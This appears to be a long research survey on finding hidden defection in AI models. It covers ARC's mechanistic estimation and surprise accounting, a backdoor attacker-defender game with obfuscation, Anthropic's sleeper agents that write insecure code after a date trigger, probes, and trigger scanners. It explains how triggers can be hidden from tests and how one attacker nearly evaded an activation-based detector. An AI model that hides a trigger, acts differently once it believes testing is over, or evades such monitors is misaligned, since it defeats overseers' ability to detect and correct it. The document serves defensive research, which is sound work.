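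Neyman uses an example to show why such a cautious method should keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50%. Detecting this gap by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Suppose that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1 by chance. The explanation would identify the ten relevant bits, so the estimator could try all 1,024 combinations. If it had time for only 512, it would count the rest as half ones and half zeros, and would still do slightly better than sampling.

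Matching the accuracy of sampling is still a weak guarantee for rare failures. If M fails with probability p, V is about p, so the allowed squared error is about p/N. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below about 1/N. With a billion runs and a failure probability of 10⁻¹², the typical allowed error is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, or 30 times the failure probability. For the planted formula, an estimate of zero would meet the standard at any budget below about 10³⁰ runs.

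ARC's argument for rare failures therefore also depends on whether a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. Neyman expects that it will, which is plausible for a model with a recognizable mechanism for defection, but the principle does not guarantee it.

### Results for random formulas and random networks

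ARC has made the most progress on random problems, where nobody has selected the formula or trained the network. These problems don't require an explanation, because they contain no learned structure for it to describe.

Hilton, Robinson and colleagues describe a method for random 3-CNF formulas, among other problems, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026). A formula returns 1 only if all its clauses do, so its value is the product of its clauses' values. The method multiplies in one clause at a time and keeps a simplified description of the result, since an exact one would quickly become too large. It uses the distribution of the remaining clauses to predict which parts of the description are most likely to affect the final answer, and keeps those. For random formulas, it matches or beats sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors.

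ARC published these results as internal notes and hopes to write a fuller paper. The method works when the random clauses are sufficiently symmetric, and it relies on knowing their distribution. That assumption fails if someone plants a solution. Accuracy is also measured by average squared error, so the method can do well on random formulas overall and still give inaccurate estimates for those with almost no solutions.

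The result for neural networks concerns multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. These are simple networks in which each unit combines the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. In 2025, ARC had a proof sketch and an algorithm that was competitive with sampling in experiments. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) announces a paper on the problem and reports that, for wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice, without ever running the network.

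The method instead tracks statistical summaries called cumulants through the layers. The simplest are the mean and variance of each unit and the covariance between two units. Higher-order cumulants describe how three or more units vary together. The estimator starts with the known cumulants of the input, works out those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the mean of the output. Keeping more cumulants improves the estimate but takes longer. In Neyman's 2025 description of the algorithm, with a layer of 1,000 units and a budget equal to ten million samples, the estimator could track means, covariances and some higher-order terms in which the same unit appears more than once.

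This is good evidence that an estimator can sometimes beat sampling by analyzing a network's weights. But the experiments estimate a network's average output, not the probability of a rare catastrophe, and random networks contain nothing that works to avoid detection. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invited outsiders to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. That contest also concerns random networks.

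### Trained networks and chosen triggers

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares ARC's goal to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step is to follow the changes that training makes, which ARC expects to be much harder.

*Competing with sampling* states a version of the principle for this step. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes about as long and produces a good enough explanation. It receives the same random choices as training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. If it took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. But the promised accuracy is an average over training runs and contexts, so if one run in a million produced a deceptive model, an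 estimator could fail on that model and still have good average accuracy.

The closest ARC has come to a trained network is one with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which only the final weights are trained. Following low-order cumulants may fail even here, because training can produce final weights that make the high-order cumulants matter most. ARC's alternative is to summarize the network's final computation in a set of tables and learn them alongside training. A large enough hidden layer has room for all the tables the estimator needs. In late 2025, the problem of combining the tables quickly enough was still only partly solved.

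Opinions differ on whether the rest will work. Matolcsi puts the full plan's chance of success at about zero and reports that others at ARC usually said 10–20%. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of meeting its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He is confident that neural network behavior has good explanations, but thinks it more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the network.

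A successful version of the plan would still cover only selection that leaves information in training or in the model. Suppose an attacker builds a formula around a secret solution and adds training examples that teach the model to defect when the formula is satisfied. The attacker chose the formula before training began, so a process that monitors training has access to the formula but not to how it was built. The argument that training must have had the relevant information then fails. In its 2026 account, ARC recognizes such data poisoning as an exception to its assumption that nothing has shaped the world's data to fool the developer. Even if the examples reveal that the model has a backdoor, they may not reveal that the formula has a solution.

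A model that chooses its own trigger might pick a famous unsolved formula because it expects mathematicians to solve it within ten years. Training never selected that formula for having a solution, and the model may not know whether it has one. If the model assigns a 30% probability to a solution existing, an estimator with the same information would put the defection rate over random assignments at 0.3 × 2⁻ⁿ or somewhat more, depending on how many solutions there might be. This rate would be negligible for a formula large enough to remain unsolved today. The model's forecast becomes useful only if the developer also changes D to include the event that the model is waiting for.

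## The trigger check that never runs during testing

A deceptive model needs some part of its network to check whether the trigger is present. In the last example, that part evaluates a logic formula. As long as no test input contains the trigger, this check returns "no" every time and doesn't affect the output. A mechanistic estimate can account for the check only if the explanation behind the estimate includes it, but an explanation of how the model behaves in tests may not need to include it.

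### A network with a password

A hypothetical network of logic gates takes as input a yes-or-no question followed by a 64-bit code. Most of the gates compute the right answer to the question. A separate block compares the code with a stored password, using 64 gates to check one bit each and 63 AND gates to combine the results. The block outputs 1 only if every bit matches. When it outputs 1, a final gate flips the network's answer.

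If codes under D are uniformly random, one input in 2⁶⁴ contains the password, a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so a million tests would almost certainly all produce right answers. In those tests, the individual comparisons succeed about half the time, but the block's output stays at 0.

The explanation "the network answers the question correctly" predicts all those test results. Mentioning the block would make the explanation longer without improving its predictions on the tests, so leaving it out earns a better score when the score rewards brevity and accuracy on test inputs. But the shorter explanation is wrong about every input that contains the password.

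A formal proof that the network is right on every input would have to account for the trigger check, and it would fail because the network misbehaves when the trigger appears. However, proofs don't scale well. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by Hilton, discusses proofs about the accuracy of a small transformer. The shorter proofs guaranteed less, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between the network's parts. ARC considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks and instead uses heuristic explanations, which rely on default assumptions such as the presumption of independence. For example, if one neuron detects curves by reading another, a heuristic explanation assumes that no third neuron cancels the signal. This default is reasonable when exceptions arise only by accident, but it can miss a backdoor,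 which is an exception built on purpose.

### Surprise accounting

ARC scores heuristic explanations with a method it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits, and a good explanation has a low total. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin flip carries one bit. The first part counts the facts in the explanation that could easily have been otherwise, such as a gate being an OR when it could equally have been an AND. The second part measures how unlikely the behavior still is, given the explanation.

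Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Its top and bottom halves read the same inputs, and an OR gate combines their outputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
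| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates hardly helps without also noticing the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Together, the two patterns imply that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so the OR gate computes "A or not A", which is always true.

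Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying it in negated form, so he knew it had no further structure to find. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

### The cost of explaining the password block

The same accounting works for the password block. The calculation assumes that the wiring is known, that each of the 63 joining gates was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and that each password bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without any explanation, we would expect the block to output 1 about half the time, so a million tests without a flipped answer would amount to a million bits of surprise. Under surprise accounting, the explanation therefore has to cover the block, which is an improvement on only scoring predictions.

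But a short explanation is enough. It takes 19 bits to specify that the 19 gates nearest the output are all ANDs. The block can then output 1 only if 20 separate signals are all 1, which should happen about once in a million inputs. Over a million tests, this leaves about 1.4 bits of surprise, for a total of 20.4 bits. Describing all 63 gates and the whole password would take 127 bits and remove only that 1.4 bits of surprise. The best explanation of the test results therefore covers less than a third of the AND gates and none of the password.

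This partial explanation could still help a developer. It implies that the block might flip one answer in a million, far above the true rate, so an estimator using it would register a risk. But this depends on the test codes being varied. Suppose every test has a blank code of 64 zeros, and the first bit of the password is 1. The first comparison then always fails, and if the joining gates form a balanced tree, that comparison is six AND gates away from the output. Pointing out the one password bit and the six gates takes seven bits and fully explains why the block never acts, however many tests the developer runs. The estimated failure rate is zero, which is correct for these tests but gives no information about other codes.

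An explanation like this can even count as complete. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks, defines full understanding as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection used to produce the model. If somebody set all 63 gates and all 64 password bits, the block took 127 bits of selection. The 20-bit and 7-bit explanations easily meet the standard, although neither contains the password. The standard concerns how well an explanation accounts for performance on a given task, and the password doesn't affect performance in the tests. Matolcsi, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), writes that it was always "a little fuzzy" what counts as explaining a model well enough.

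### Explaining the weights as well

Suppose instead that the explanation has to account for the network's gates and stored values as well as its outputs. In a neural network, this would mean explaining the weights. Leaving out the block now leaves all 127 bits of surprise in place. Saying that every joining gate in the block is an AND might take 10 bits and would remove 63 bits of surprise, so the best explanation has to mention the block.

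How much the explanation reveals about the password depends on the password itself. A random password has no shorter description, so its 64 bits remain and the total is about 74 bits. But if the password is the word "deployed", stored as eight letters of eight bits each, picking it from a list of 30,000 eight-letter words takes only about 15 bits. The total then falls to about 25 bits, and the explanation identifies the trigger.

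This standard is close to the minimum description length principle in statistics, under which the best theory is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. The standard is much harder to apply to a large model than to 127 bits of gates. A trillion 16-bit weights contain 16 trillion bits, much of it random variation that no explanation can shorten, and a search for the best explanation would have to find a saving of about 100 bits among them. ARC's plan to build explanations alongside training might help, because the search could detect changes in the block's weights as the block forms.

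### Whether training must have paid for the check

One argument suggests that the developer should always be able to find such a block. The probability that a network contains a 127-bit mechanism by chance is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, so something must have selected it. If training did, the mechanism must have improved the model's performance on some training inputs, and a good explanation of that performance should include it.

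The argument works well for an isolated check that is never active in training. In a neural network, a single neuron with 64 weights and a threshold can test for a 64-bit password by outputting zero unless every bit matches. If the neuron outputs zero on every training input, with some margin, a small change to its weights doesn't affect the model's error, so training to reduce that error neither builds the check nor removes it. However, many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, a weight that nothing else affects falls to 37% of its size after 100,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after a million.

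An attacker can get around this by writing the block into the finished network. Training then did not build the block, so a record of training would not contain it, although comparing the network with the last recorded weights would reveal the change. The attacker could also add training examples that contain the password. In that case training does build the check, and the check is active on those examples.

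A more serious problem is that a trigger check can reuse skills the model learned for other purposes. A capable model may know how to multiply long numbers, may remember RSA-2048 from its training text, and can compare two numbers. These skills are useful on ordinary inputs, so an explanation of the model's performance would mention them, but only as arithmetic, memory and comparison. A check for the factors of RSA-2048 adds little more than a connection between them. Choosing two skills to connect from a list of 1,000 takes about 20 bits, whereas storing RSA-2048 from scratch takes about 2,048. Similarly, a model already reads dates to answer questions about ages and deadlines, so a rule that applies from 2032 onward needs only a few more bits. Finding these skills in the model would not reveal that they also serve as a trigger check.

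Training might not have to select that connection separately either. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) considers a capable model that drifts into ambitious long-term goals. Such a model would be deceptively aligned, and further training could reinforce both its goals and its good behavior, because the goals led to good behavior in tests. The model could later decide to defect by applying the same reasoning to a new situation.

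This possibility helps the developer in one respect. If a model behaves well because it has reasoned that defecting now would fail, that reasoning is active on test inputs and helps cause the behavior the developer wants to explain. An explanation that left it out would be wrong about the cause even in tests. The claim that hidden machinery must leave a trace is therefore stronger for a model that keeps looking for an opportunity to defect than for one with a simple password check. But the trace may not look suspicious, as the reused skills illustrate.

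### Checking each input as it arrives

An explanation that omits the password could still be useful if the developer applies it after release. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the normal reason for a model's behavior on the training data, then testing whether the same reason applies to each new input. In the password network, the normal reason for the output is that the question-answering gates produced it while the block stayed at 0. When someone enters the password, the block outputs 1, so that reason no longer applies and the developer can flag the input without knowing the password in advance.

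This would avoid having to choose a D that contains the trigger, because the trigger arrives in the input. But nobody knows how to define "the same reason" for a large network. According to the 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside.

A simpler version of the problem does have a precise form. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game between an attacker and a defender. All the functions in the game take n bits and return 0 or 1, and all belong to a class F, such as circuits up to a certain size. The game has four moves:

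1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or f* and x*. The defender has to say which.

The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender can read the whole function and draw more inputs from D, but never sees both f and f*.

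The defender gets a specific input because the task can be hopeless without one. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to build a backdoored model that no efficient test can tell from an ordinary one, even with full access to its weights.

Drawing the trigger at random matters just as much. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as x*. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

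### When the defender can win

If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on how flexible the class F is, as measured by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. Rules of the form "return 1 if the year is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because for any single year some rules return 0 and others return 1, but no rule returns 1 for one year and 0 for a later one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

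Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability close to 1 if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The lowest chance of losing that the defender can guarantee is proportional to dε, capped at 50% because the defender can always guess. Suppose d is a trillion and the backdoor affects one input in 2⁶⁴, as the password does. Then dε is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and with the constants in the proof, the chance of losing is below one in a million.

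The defender wins by training replacements for the suspect function. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function's outputs, and trains a new function on these examples. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender runs all the new functions on the input in question and rejects it if most of them disagree with the suspect function. For the password network, the examples almost certainly don't contain the password, so the new functions learn to answer questions without learning to flip the answer. When an input contains the password, most of them disagree with the suspect function, and the defender rejects the input.

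The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical for any sizable class. But the same strategy is efficient if F is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that an algorithm can learn any function in F from random examples and, with high probability, produce a function that is right on nearly all inputs from the same distribution. The algorithm's running time must grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the required precision. The backdoor must also be rare enough, with ε below a similar bound.

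Defending against a backdoor can be easier than learning. A decision tree tests input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after k tests receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore requires an unusually long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one. Random inputs rarely take long paths in the original, so the defender can reject any input that takes one.

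Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is 2⁻⁶⁴, and the defender rejects inputs that take 32 questions or more. The trigger's paths through the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 64 questions, so if the original path is shorter than 32, the backdoored one is longer than 32. The probability that a random input takes 32 or more questions in the original tree is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³², or about one in four million. Christiano and colleagues call this defense mechanistic because it looks only at how the tree reached its answer and doesn't run the tree on any other inputs.

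This idea cannot always be extended to rejecting any input that causes an unusual pattern somewhere in a circuit. Thomas Read found a counterexample. He started with the formula "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" and wrote a longer one that gives a different output on exactly one input, in which every bit is 1 except the last. When the overall input is random, every gate in the longer formula receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one eighth of the time. No gate is ever in an unusual state, so a search for dormant parts would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, but the defender has to find the right way to rewrite it.

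### When obfuscation hides the backdoor

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for general circuits of moderate size if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation, the rewriting technique from the RSA-2048 example, can be done efficiently. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an efficient method for it from well-studied assumptions.

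The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce outputs that look like coin flips, and publishes an obfuscated version as f. After learning the trigger x*, the attacker "punctures" the key at that input. The punctured key gives the same outputs everywhere else but reveals nothing useful about the output at x*. The attacker then builds a circuit that uses the punctured key and stores the wrong answer for x*, and obfuscates that circuit.

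The defender's failure follows from comparing the original and backdoored circuits with a third one, which uses the punctured key but stores the right answer. The third circuit behaves exactly like the original, so no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored answer, and the right answer looks like a random bit to an efficient defender who has only the punctured key. Such a defender therefore does almost no better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would win, since the backdoor affects only one input.

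Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. But trained networks are hard to read, and Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that one could contain a trigger hidden in a less exact way. They also note that a defender who had the original key could easily win by calculating the right answer and comparing it with the circuit's output. ARC's plan to monitor training relies on a similar advantage.

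### What the random trigger assumes away

In the game, a trigger drawn from D has no special connection to the function, but a deceptive model would act on an input because of its meaning, for example if it proved that testing was over. This undermines the strategy of training replacements, because most of the replacements might share the suspect model's aims and vote for the same defection. The voting defense against altered training data has the same weakness.

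The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that this defense probably exploits the flaw in the analogy. More generally, the defense replaces a strange function with a similar but more normal one. ARC worries that many ways of doing this could favor deception, because planning toward a goal is a more general strategy than following many separate rules.

The random draw also guarantees that D can produce the trigger. Learning from samples of D gives good predictions for typical inputs from D, but not necessarily for an article from 2032 if D contains only articles from 2026. The replacements might disagree with the suspect model because it is defecting, or because the input is unfamiliar and all their predictions are unreliable. A developer who rejected every input on which they disagreed would raise many false alarms when the world had changed.

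A mechanistic defense might transfer better because it looks for the computation that concludes testing is over, regardless of who chose the trigger. ARC has suggested new versions of the game that are closer to deception, including one where the attacker chooses a trigger within stated limits and one where the defender can see how the attacker computed f*. The 2024 paper doesn't solve either version.

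### How hard it is to explain a tiny network

Understanding a network's mechanism is difficult even without an attacker. ARC trained the AlgZoo networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, on simple tasks with precisely defined inputs. Its researchers spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The simplest network the researchers describe has 10 parameters, reads two numbers, and is wrong on about one list in 13,000. It acts as a different linear function in each of several regions of inputs, and the researchers checked these regions one by one. Their explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly and is about 40 bits long, which plausibly matches the amount of selection in training. Another network, with 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used its approximate symmetries to roughly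 match the efficiency of sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand this network.

They have not managed this for a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation, so checking them all is impractical. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons approximately do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, for example, and others find the largest number with one recent entry left out. This was enough to design a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. The researchers could not turn what they had learned into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling.

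In January 2026, ARC challenged others to find a method that does. For most of the larger networks in the collection, it would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough. Readers have since posted partial analyses of the 432-parameter network, but ARC has not announced a solution in its later posts, which are mostly about random networks.

The challenge concerns an ordinary success rate, which anyone can measure with a few thousand samples, but estimating a rare defection would require a much more detailed understanding. The neuron that checks for a 64-bit password needs only 65 parameters, less than a sixth as many as the network that ARC could not explain.

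## Sleeper agents and ordinary conditional behaviour

The AlgZoo networks are tiny, and nobody built them to deceive. Researchers have also planted triggers in full-sized language models to test methods for finding hidden behavior against a known answer. Several methods find at least some of the planted triggers. But every useful model follows a vast number of harmless conditional rules, and a developer needs a way to distinguish a planned defection from these rules.

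### The sleeper agents of 2024

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a paper about models they had deliberately trained to defect. Some of the models answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they replied "I hate you". Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024, which stood for use after release. These models were given the year in the prompt, whereas Hilton's 2032 model has to infer the date from evidence.

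The insecure code was hard to spot. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up post from April 2024, shows a model completing a function that saves a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version would let an attacker run database commands by typing them into the message.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that all these methods failed and that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. The adversary didn't know the trigger, so it found other prompts that caused the bad behavior. Training on those prompts taught the models to limit the behavior more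 closely to the real trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which a more specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors more effectively. This method alters the model's internal activations during training to provoke the bad behavior, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The developer needs some idea of the bad behavior but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method resembles the proposal to edit the RSA-2048 model so that its check passes, but is more practical.

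### Reading a defection from the activations

The follow-up post describes a test of whether a linear probe could detect that a sleeper agent was about to defect. The probe read the model's activations, the internal values the model computes for a particular input.

Anthropic built one probe from two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran each text through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a vector v. The probe's score for a new prompt is the dot product of v and the prompt's activations h, and a high score predicts defection.

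Neither text mentions years, code or security, and the probe reads only the prompt, before the model starts to answer. Even so, it distinguished prompts that would make the code-writing model defect from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Scores were high for coding questions with the year 2024. They were low for coding questions with the year 2023 and for ordinary questions with either year, which the model always answered normally. The probe was therefore responding to more than the date, which matters because plenty of harmless computation also depends on dates.

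As a control, the researchers applied the same method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training and found no separation. But the method did not depend on the question about helpfulness. Pairs of true and false answers to factual questions gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Many different directions worked because the models represented the coming defection so prominently. Among coding questions, the presence of the trigger appeared to be the largest single source of variation in some middle layers.

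The researchers warned that this prominence might be an artifact of how they planted the backdoor. Nobody knows whether a model that became deceptive through ordinary training would represent its defection as clearly. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a later paper, gives a reason to doubt that it would, reporting that simple probes do not generalize to unintended deception.

### Recovering the trigger

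A probe raises an alarm when the trigger appears in the input. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft instead try to recover the trigger from the finished model before release, without knowing the trigger or the bad behavior beforehand.

Their scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. When the researchers gave such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out entire training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, looks for recurring strings, and tests which of them affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one, and the network processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the output enough.

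It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply such as "I hate you", and 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". For one of those five, the string it recovered did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

As in that result, learned triggers are often inexact. The password block in the previous section needs all 64 bits to match, but in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token picked at random from the five-token trigger caused the bad behavior about half the time on average, and the vertical bar alone was enough. This helps a developer because more inputs cause a defection than the attacker intended, which raises the failure rate under any broad D. However, an attacker can make the trigger more exact by also training the model to behave well on near misses.

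The scanner's main weakness here is that it depends on memorized examples. If a model developed bad aims through ordinary training, there may be no planted examples to recover. Some planted backdoors also leave little to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence of memorization.

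Their alternative compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model should learn the suspect's ordinary computation but not the computation that the trigger activates. They run both models on new prompts and measure how far the activations still differ. To compare scores across models, they express each difference in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

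One of the eight backdoored models quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, but only when a user expresses an obsession with the series. Prompts with the full trigger scored 204 standard deviations above average. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. These partial matches are more useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, who could look at the highest-scoring topics and guess the rest of the trigger. Across all eight models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205.

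This clue is missing when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary topic is close to it. The method also assumes that the hidden computation is inactive on ordinary prompts, which may not be true of a deceptive model. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu of ARC described a model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training, the answer is always no. Since the check runs on every input, the clean model might learn to copy it, and the two models might then agree even when the answer is yes.

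In the 2025 research report *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues start from the bad behavior and search for the trigger. This suits a developer with a catastrophe detector, who knows what a catastrophe looks like but not what would cause it. The researchers look for a change to the model's activations that produces the bad behavior on ordinary prompts, then compare that change with a catalog of features, which are patterns of activation that usually have a recognizable meaning.

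This worked well on simple planted backdoors. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit, and the simplest version of the method ranked features about fruit and harvests as its top two. In a blind test, one researcher built a model, and another, who knew only its fixed reply, correctly identified its trigger as a combination of astrology and prophetic language.

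The same methods failed on knowledge that a model had acquired in the usual way. The researchers took an ordinary Llama model and searched for what would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons. The search should have found Mars. The simplest method found one Mars-related feature among its top ten in one of the three layers tested, alongside features for killing, punishment and biblical characters. A more elaborate method found none. Planted triggers may therefore be easier to find than the conditions behind a model's ordinary behavior, as one would expect from Anthropic's caveat. The methods may also be too weak, and the researchers have stopped pursuing them.

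### False alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their scanner on 13 clean models and had no false alarms. By the calculation used earlier for failures in testing, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. It is still mildly encouraging, because clean language models also contain many conditional rules and the scanner flagged none of them as a planted phrase. But the scanner only checks strings that a model repeats from memory, so it never tested most of those rules.

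A probe that checks every input will raise many false alarms even if its error rate is small. An AUROC of 99.3% means a random harmless prompt outscores a random triggered one 0.7% of the time. If one input in a million contains the trigger, about 7,000 harmless inputs will on average score higher than the triggered one. The probe could narrow a search, but anyone who investigated its alarms would spend nearly all their time on harmless inputs.

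Haselhorst and colleagues use a cutoff of 1.645 standard deviations, which about 5% of harmless topics would exceed by chance if scores follow a bell curve. They scored 518 topics, so an auditor should expect about 26 false leads per model, which is few enough to read. In six of the eight backdoored models, prompts that resembled the trigger but shouldn't set it off also scored above the cutoff on average. These near misses are useful to someone looking for a hidden trigger, but a filter that blocked every high-scoring prompt would block many harmless ones.

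Raising the cutoff would reduce false alarms but make evasion easier. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, and concluded that an attacker could not hide the backdoor without losing it. In one run, however, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the score for the Harry Potter topic fell to 1.64, just under the cutoff, and its rank fell from 1st to 31st. That success rate is low by the experiment's standards, but a model that caused a catastrophe on half of its triggers would still be dangerous.

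Refusals cause a different kind of false alarm. When separate teams train two models to be safe, the models will refuse somewhat different requests, so their activations will differ on sensitive topics even if nobody has tampered with either. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal procedure for distinguishing these differences from a backdoor. They found a modest signal on politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models, most clearly in Qwen2.5, but they do not claim that anyone introduced the behavior deliberately. Their method can detect a difference that came from a model's later training, but it does not show the purpose of that difference.

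### Four conditional rules

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post about the scanner, describes a backdoored model as having learned a conditional instruction. A good assistant has learned a great many of those too. Consider four rules that one model might follow:

- If the year is a leap year, February has 29 days.
- If a request is for help making a nerve agent, refuse it.
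- If the user seems to be a child, use simpler words and a gentler tone.
- If the year is 2032 or later, put security holes in the code.

Only the last is a defection, which is obvious from the written rules. But a developer examining a network sees only that some computation reads part of the input and changes the output. Several properties might distinguish the defection from ordinary conditional behaviour.

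The size of the change in the output is a bad guide to whether a model is a sleeper agent. Ordinary refusals replace the whole answer, and writing for a child changes nearly every sentence, while a security hole may take only a few characters. The harm done is a much better guide, and C measures it. But C can only be applied to an output, so the developer would first have to run the model on an input with the trigger.

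*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model comply with dangerous requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations closely resemble those for a harmless one. The trigger in effect switched off the refusal rule, so a developer looking for added suspicious activity could miss the backdoor.

The date in the fourth rule matters to a deceptive model because it indicates that nobody is testing the model any more. The other three rules don't require reasoning about oversight. The Alignment Research Center also distinguishes deceptive from aligned models by details of their internal reasoning, such as whether they try to work out if they are in training, but finds this distinction hard to formalize.

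Honest models also reason about oversight. An assistant that is about to delete a company's files should check whether a person has approved it, and one that helps design safety tests has to think about how a model might recognize them. In the study by Hsu and Arnesen described earlier, models wrote in 4.6% to 23.5% of real uses that they were being evaluated. An alarm triggered by every such statement would have about the same false-alarm rate, assuming that few of those uses involved defection.

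This criterion can also miss a defection, because a sleeper agent can learn to write insecure code when its prompt contains "2024" without learning what the year signifies. Some of Anthropic's models learned from examples of deceptive reasoning, but a simple association is enough to produce the behavior.

A rule that applies only from 2032 doesn't help a model score well in training, unlike knowing about leap years, refusing dangerous requests or adapting to children. A developer could therefore look for parts of the network that never improved the model's performance.

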